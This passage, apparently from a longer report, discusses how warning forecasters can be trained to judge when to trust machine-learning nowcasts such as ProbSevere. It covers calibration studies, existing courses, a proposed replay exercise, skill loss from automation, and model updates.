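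None of these studies involved warning forecasters who had to catch a known error. A useful test would include storms that the model gets wrong for a reason an explanation could reveal. For example, ProbSevere underrates some storms that have little lightning. Half the forecasters would see only a low probability for a rotating storm, and the other half would also see that the lack of lightning had lowered it. If the explanation works, the second group should warn on that storm more often without warning on more of the harmless low-lightning storms. If they warn more often on both, the explanation has only lowered their threshold for warning.

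### Accurate probabilities and people's decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated probability helps only if people act on it sensibly. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 online workers, who were not forecasters. For each of 20 predictions of the chance of rain, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, then learned whether it had rained. Some saw the raw output of a neural network, whose stated confidence was off by about 9 percentage points on average, and others a calibrated version that was off by less than 1 point.

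Calibration made almost no difference to how much people trusted the model or how strongly their decisions correlated with its predictions. The result was much the same when another 175 people judged loan applications with the help of a similar model.

A further adjustment, based on prospect theory, did strengthen the correlation. The theory holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. To bring people's impressions closer to the truth, the researchers lowered the small calibrated probabilities and raised the large ones, showing about 90% when the true figure was 80%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the adjusted numbers significantly more closely than they followed the accurate ones.

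However, correlation is a questionable measure of good decisions. The calibration method never reverses the order of two predictions, so it had little scope to change the correlation. Also, someone who follows the cost-loss rule would cancel the activity only when the probability of rain exceeds their threshold. Another person who becomes steadily more inclined to cancel as the probability rises might score a higher correlation without making better choices. The experiment does show that accurate numbers alone didn't bring these people's decisions into line with the predictions, but accuracy may still be useful to someone with a clear rule for acting on it.

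Warning forecasters could have a rule to warn at a set probability, and the exaggerated numbers would then be dangerous. Under the paper's formula, a true probability of 12% would be displayed as about 6%. A forecaster whose office warned of flash floods at 10% would apply the rule correctly and issue no warning, even though the true probability was above the threshold.

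## Training forecasters to use opaque guidance

An instructor could explain in a few minutes that a display exaggerates its probabilities, and forecasters could then correct for it. Teaching them to recognise the few storms that a nowcast gets wrong is much harder, because its predictions come without explanations and most forecasters will rarely see it fail badly.

### What forecasters want to know, and when

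Before interviewing their 16 forecasters, Cains and colleagues asked them to recall a severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, the forecasters rated 20 possible features of new guidance, or facts about it, as essential, useful or unnecessary. They rated the list twice, once for training and once for work on shift.

At least half of the 16 forecasters considered seven of the 20 items essential both in training and on shift. These included the situations in which the model tends to go wrong, its past accuracy, its inputs, and the ability to compare its output with observations. Other items mattered mainly in one setting. For training, all 16 thought it essential or useful to know why the guidance works or fails, how it produces its output and what data its developers trained it on. Most also thought it essential to examine the guidance's predictions for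 past cases. On shift, most wanted to compare the guidance with similar guidance for the same time and to see how its forecast had changed.

Those last two checks are quick, but they test whether guidance is consistent, not whether it is accurate. If ProbSevere rates a shallow, rotating storm at 5% on five scans in a row, and a second product built on the same radar data also rates it low, the guidance passes both checks. To recognize that the rating is too low, a forecaster would have to know beforehand that both products tend to underrate shallow storms.

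Teaching forecasters about a model's inputs could also encourage errors of omission. One interviewee said that knowing which measurements went into the output would remove the need to check them separately. Skipping those checks would save time on a busy shift, but the measurements are often what would reveal an error in the output.

The forecasters also differed in how much training they thought they needed. One thought the slides from the interview were enough to start training staff, while others wanted repeated hands-on use first. Wirz and colleagues sorted their 29 interviewees into four groups, from those who knew little about AI to those with formal training in it, so a single introductory course would be too basic for some and too advanced for others.

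### Courses in 2025 and 2026

New forecasters at the National Weather Service receive a lot of training in issuing warnings. According to CIWRO's *Warning Decision Training Division* (2025), they complete 60 hours of online lessons and then travel to Oklahoma for workshops. There they practice on a simulator that replays past weather in the software they use at work. CIWRO, the University of Oklahoma institute whose staff run this training with federal instructors, reports that 455 new forecasters have trained in warning operations since 2021 and that Weather Service staff have completed 121,354 hours of its courses. Those figures don't measure how much better the trainees became at issuing warnings.

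Forecasters can later take the Warning Operations Course, mostly in their second or third year, according to the National Weather Service. Its human factors track would be a natural place to teach automation bias. The track takes about nine hours, including an hour and a half on how forecasters think and decide, and a two-hour simulation. But the topic descriptions in the agency's *Warning Operations Course (WOC)* do not mention AI or automation, though individual lessons may cover them. The catalogue in the agency's *Warning Decision Training Division* lists courses on radar, warning software and other tools, but none devoted to AI.

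Lessons on particular machine-learning tools are short. CIRA, a Colorado State University institute that hosts satellite training, offers a 20-minute lesson on LightningCast, which uses satellite images to predict the chance of lightning in the next hour. A 30-minute CIRA lesson covers the older, statistical version 2 of ProbSevere and includes past cases and validation statistics. CIRA's *Severe Thunderstorm Forecasting Course* takes about five hours, including quizzes, and devotes one of its eight modules to ProbSevere. A forecaster can learn what a tool predicts and where it is weak in half an hour, but probably needs longer to learn to recognise those weaknesses in a developing storm.

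Other courses teach machine learning in general. In early 2022 the meteorologist Paul Roebber gave the Weather Service four lectures, which CIRA's *ML Overview* lists among its teaching material. That October, in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Activity*, Roebber (2022) named a lack of staff training among the main obstacles to using AI in the service. He did not think every employee needed to be able to build a model, but he wanted them all to know enough to recognise AI's opportunities and pitfalls. The review drew on contributions from Weather Service practitioners and academics who develop or apply AI tools. It is good evidence of what they thought was missing, but it did not test how well forecasters understood AI.

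More courses have appeared since then:

- COMET, a US programme that provides online training for meteorologists, carries a self-paced beginner's course on machine learning for Earth scientists, according to NSF Unidata (2026), which created it.
- The American Meteorological Society's *SatMOC 2026 Short Course Announcement* (2026) advertised 16 hours of online training in June 2026 on using AI with satellite data.
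- NOAA's modelling centre taught participants to run AI weather models and check their forecasts, as EPIC's *Advancing Weather Prediction with AI* describes.
- In November 2025 a European series, ECMWF's *Machine Learning for operational forecasters* (2025), covered what forecasters need to know to use the centre's own machine-learning models.

The European series comes closest to teaching forecasters how to use a model's output at work, but its models forecast days ahead, so forecasters have time to check them against other models. The American courses are more useful to people who develop or evaluate models, since someone could learn from them how to train a neural network but not when to doubt one at a warning desk.

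The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is running a pilot project to help weather services adopt AI nowcasts. More than 70 experts from weather services, universities and companies attended its workshop in Jeju, South Korea, in September 2025. According to WMO's article *AI-Powered Nowcasting is a game changer for weather prediction and early warnings* (2025), they discussed technical guidelines, shared code and ways to transfer the technology, especially to developing countries. The article does not mention a course for the forecasters who would use the nowcasts.

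### How trainers have evaluated their courses

None of the descriptions of these AI courses and lessons mentions testing whether forecasters used guidance better afterwards. Even for ordinary warning training, some evaluations have measured only satisfaction. *A Case in Experiential Learning*, by Spannagle, Holtz and colleagues, describes a contest that Weather Service trainers added to a severe-weather course in 2011. Over 17 weeks, students forecast where severe weather would occur and explained their reasoning. They received scores based on storm reports and could discuss their forecasts with an instructor each week. Thirty-six students met all the requirements.

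Students and their supervisors praised the contest in surveys, and many students felt it had improved their skills. But Spannagle and colleagues acknowledged having no objective way to measure improvement, and planned to test participants before and after the next course. The contest was also voluntary, so if those who finished it had scored higher, their enthusiasm could have been the reason.

*Continuing Warning Decision Assessments with Enhanced Simulations* (Zwink, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) describes six one-hour simulated cases that automatically save each warning for later scoring. The team collected data from 193 simulations at offices in and around Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas. Early results showed that forecasters varied unexpectedly in when they issued tornado warnings for classic supercells, which should be among the easier storms to agree on. The paper does not report whether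 the training reduced this variation, and the simulations did not test AI guidance. But simulations that replay a storm and save every warning already provide most of what trainers need to teach and test reliance on a nowcast.

### A replay exercise, step by step

No published study appears to have trained warning forecasters to judge when to follow a learned nowcast. A replay exercise might work as follows:

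1. The instructor chooses past storms, including some that the nowcast got wrong.
2. The forecaster examines the radar without the nowcast, then records a probability and whether to warn.
3. The nowcast appears, and the forecaster points to radar evidence for or against it before deciding again.
4. The replay continues, and the forecaster sees what the storm did.
5. After many storms, the instructor shows the forecaster which changes of mind helped and which did harm.

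It is easier to choose storms for forecasters to practise on with a learned nowcast than with a physical model, because the learned nowcast costs less to rerun. Roebber cites an estimate of about $15 million to rerun one global ensemble over 30 years of past weather. A learned nowcast that runs in seconds or minutes could be rerun on a few hundred old storms for very little money. But the storms must not come from the model's training data. The nowcast would probably do better on those than on new storms, and forecasters would learn to trust it too much.

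Some evidence supports showing trainees cases where the guidance failed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not as thoroughly as they should have. However, the participants weren't forecasters, and the task didn't involve monitoring storms.

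A training exercise needs to include far more nowcast failures than a forecaster would see at work, which creates another problem. Suppose that the nowcast gets half of the storms wrong in the exercise but only one in 20 at work, and that a certain radar signature appears in 80% of the storms it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right.

| | Exercise | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | 100 | 1,000 |
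| Nowcast wrong, signature present | 40 | 40 |
| Nowcast right, signature present | 5 | 95 |
| Chance that the nowcast is wrong when the signature is present | 89% | 30% |

A forecaster who learned from the exercise to reject the nowcast whenever the signature appeared would usually be wrong to do so at work. A 30% chance that the nowcast is wrong could still justify warning on a storm it rates as harmless, because a missed flood or tornado does much more harm than a false alarm. The same chance would not justify cancelling a warning the nowcast supports. Instructors should therefore tell forecasters how often the nowcast fails in practice and end the exercise with an ordinary mix of storms.

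In the second step, forecasters commit to a decision before seeing the nowcast, so the instructor can see which decisions it changed. Committing first also gives them practice at reading radar unaided, and it may protect them from being misled, as it seemed to protect the lay people in the mock criminal cases. Forecasters may not keep the habit at work, where ProbSevere's contours are usually already on the screen, unless they can hide the contours until they have made a first assessment.

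The third step has the least evidence behind it. In Short's snowfall experiments, raw data did not help students catch wrong forecasts. Forecasters can read radar, so they might do better, but the exercise would have to test this.

Seeing the outcome may teach forecasters less than it seems to. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites research showing that learning the right answer after each judgement does not by itself make people's probabilities better calibrated. A single storm also rarely shows whether a probability was right.

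This is why the exercise needs the final step. Calibration training has mostly combined expert instruction with feedback on each person's own errors, and estimating how far someone's probabilities are off often takes at least 100 judgements. If a one-hour replay allowed ten judgements, collecting 100 would take ten hours, slightly longer than the whole human factors track. Offices would probably have to spread the exercise over a season or more.

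### Learning calibration from an AI

A cheaper approach would be to let forecasters learn by watching a model's probabilities. The same November 2026 study tested this with 300 people recruited online and not selected for expertise. They judged the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead, and in a final test they had no help.

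The AI, a neural network, was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw probabilities corrected to match the model's accuracy, and a third saw only a yes or no. In the final test, only the first group was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the cells were blasts, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

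This makes sense because the novice participants were overconfident at the start. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. A well-calibrated model that is right 94% of the time should give near-certain probabilities for most images, so it gave the participants no reason to become more cautious. The poorly calibrated model's confidence levels happened to suit them better.

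But they did not learn which cells deserved more confidence. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no sign that seeing either set of probabilities helped people pick out the difficult images. A similar result in forecasters would mean that they became less confident overall but no better at recognising storms the nowcast had misjudged.

Greater general caution could even do harm in warning work. Participants knew that half of the cells were blasts, so it was sensible to move extreme answers toward 50%. If forecasters learned to lower a probability of 98% to 87.5%, the same adjustment would raise 2% to 12.5%. An office that warned at 10% would then issue warnings for storms with only a 2% chance of flooding. Forecasters of rare hazards need to move their probabilities toward how often the hazard occurs, not toward 50%.

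The study, however, cites an experiment in which working with an AI moved people's confidence toward the AI's, which worsened the calibration of those who were already overconfident. Forecasters who spent a season with an overconfident ensemble such as NowcastNet's might become overconfident too. Nobody has tested this on forecasters, and the blood-cell study tested people in the same session, so it can't show how long such an effect lasts.

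### Does guidance erode forecasters' skill?

Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% in the three months before its introduction to 22% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, even experts can lose skill within months.

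Airline pilots show a more mixed pattern. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

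Reading a storm on radar is much more like those mental tasks than like steering. The comparison suggests that forecasters could keep their skill if they kept working out what a storm was doing while the guidance was on, and could lose it if they only waited for the guidance to change. But neither study involved forecasters. Canada's Project Phoenix is more relevant because it found that dependence on models was harming forecasters' performance. However, forecasters can perform badly because they have stopped using a skill they still have, in which case a reminder to look at the data would be enough. Other warnings are opinion, such as the one in a forecaster's blog, *Weather or Not*, against using AI as a "crutch". Snellman's fear that forecasters would lose their skill through lack of practice therefore remains plausible but untested for radar analysis.

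Forecasters can lose skill for reasons other than guidance, even if guidance is easy to blame. One student in the 2011 contest worked in an area that had almost no rain for much of the contest and thought they would have become "rusty" without the exercise. An office can go a whole season without a tornado, and its forecasters may get worse at reading velocity whether or not they use ProbSevere. They may not notice the decline, because good guidance would compensate for it on most shifts.

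Practicing without guidance is the obvious remedy for skill loss, and the simulators make it possible. It conflicts somewhat with the division's advice for seasonal training, "train as you play", since forecasters have guidance at work. An office could do both by having forecasters work a few storms each spring with the nowcast hidden and a few with it visible. If the cases were of similar difficulty from year to year, a decline in performance on only the unaided ones would be an early sign of skill loss. To find out whether unaided practice prevents that loss, trainers would need to give some forecasters more of it than others and compare them a year or two later. No published study seems to have done this with warning forecasters.

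### When the model changes

One of the forecasters that Cains and colleagues interviewed described relying on a favourite model: "I know what it's good at, and I can adjust to that." Much of what forecasters learn from experience with guidance is how to make such adjustments, and an update that improves the model can suddenly make them wrong. Suppose an old nowcast gave a 30% probability of flooding to storms that caused it 15% of the time, and a forecaster learned to halve its numbers. The developers then fix the fault, and the new version gives the same storms 15%. A forecaster who still halves the number gets 7.5%, and an office that warns at 10% issues no warning.

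ProbSevere has already changed in ways that could cause this. Sieglaff (2023) told forecasters that version 3's tornado probability rises earlier than version 2's in storms that produce tornadoes. A forecaster used to version 2 might expect to see clear rotation on radar by the time the probability climbs, and might dismiss version 3's earlier rise as a false alarm. Sieglaff also listed better calibration for storms that form in strong wind shear with little available energy. Such storms are often shallow, and forecasters who had learned to distrust version 2 on them would have to work out how much of that distrust to keep. Some is still warranted, because ProbSevere's 2025 quick guide still lists shallow storms among its weaknesses.

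Training material does not always change when the model does. CIMSS's *Training materials* has separate videos and slides for versions 2 and 3, which at least makes it clear that they are different tools. COMET generally updates its lessons when a sponsor reports a new tool or new research, and otherwise contacts sponsors itself. The Weather Service issues new editions of some warning courses each year, but that is too slow for a nowcast that changes in the middle of the storm season. Forecasters also could not tell from a note listing improved scores which of their habits to drop.

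A short replay of past storms could prepare forecasters for a model update more efficiently than repeating the whole course. The developers would run the old and new versions on the same storms and pick those where the difference would change a warning. If the two versions fell on opposite sides of the office's warning threshold for eight storms in 100, forecasters would study those eight and what happened in each. They would also need to see any storms that both versions got wrong, so that they did not assume the update had fixed everything.

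A tool's behaviour can also change without a new version. In 2025 a new satellite, GOES-19, was due to replace GOES-16, whose images had been used to train LightningCast. Cintineo and colleagues report that scientists evaluated the model on GOES-19 data before the switch. Forecasters would have seen the same product name and the same contours, with nothing to suggest that they might need to check what they had learned about the tool's errors. Some of the interviewed forecasters believed that such models keep learning as they run. Anyone who believed this would have expected the tool to improve, even though only its input data had changed.
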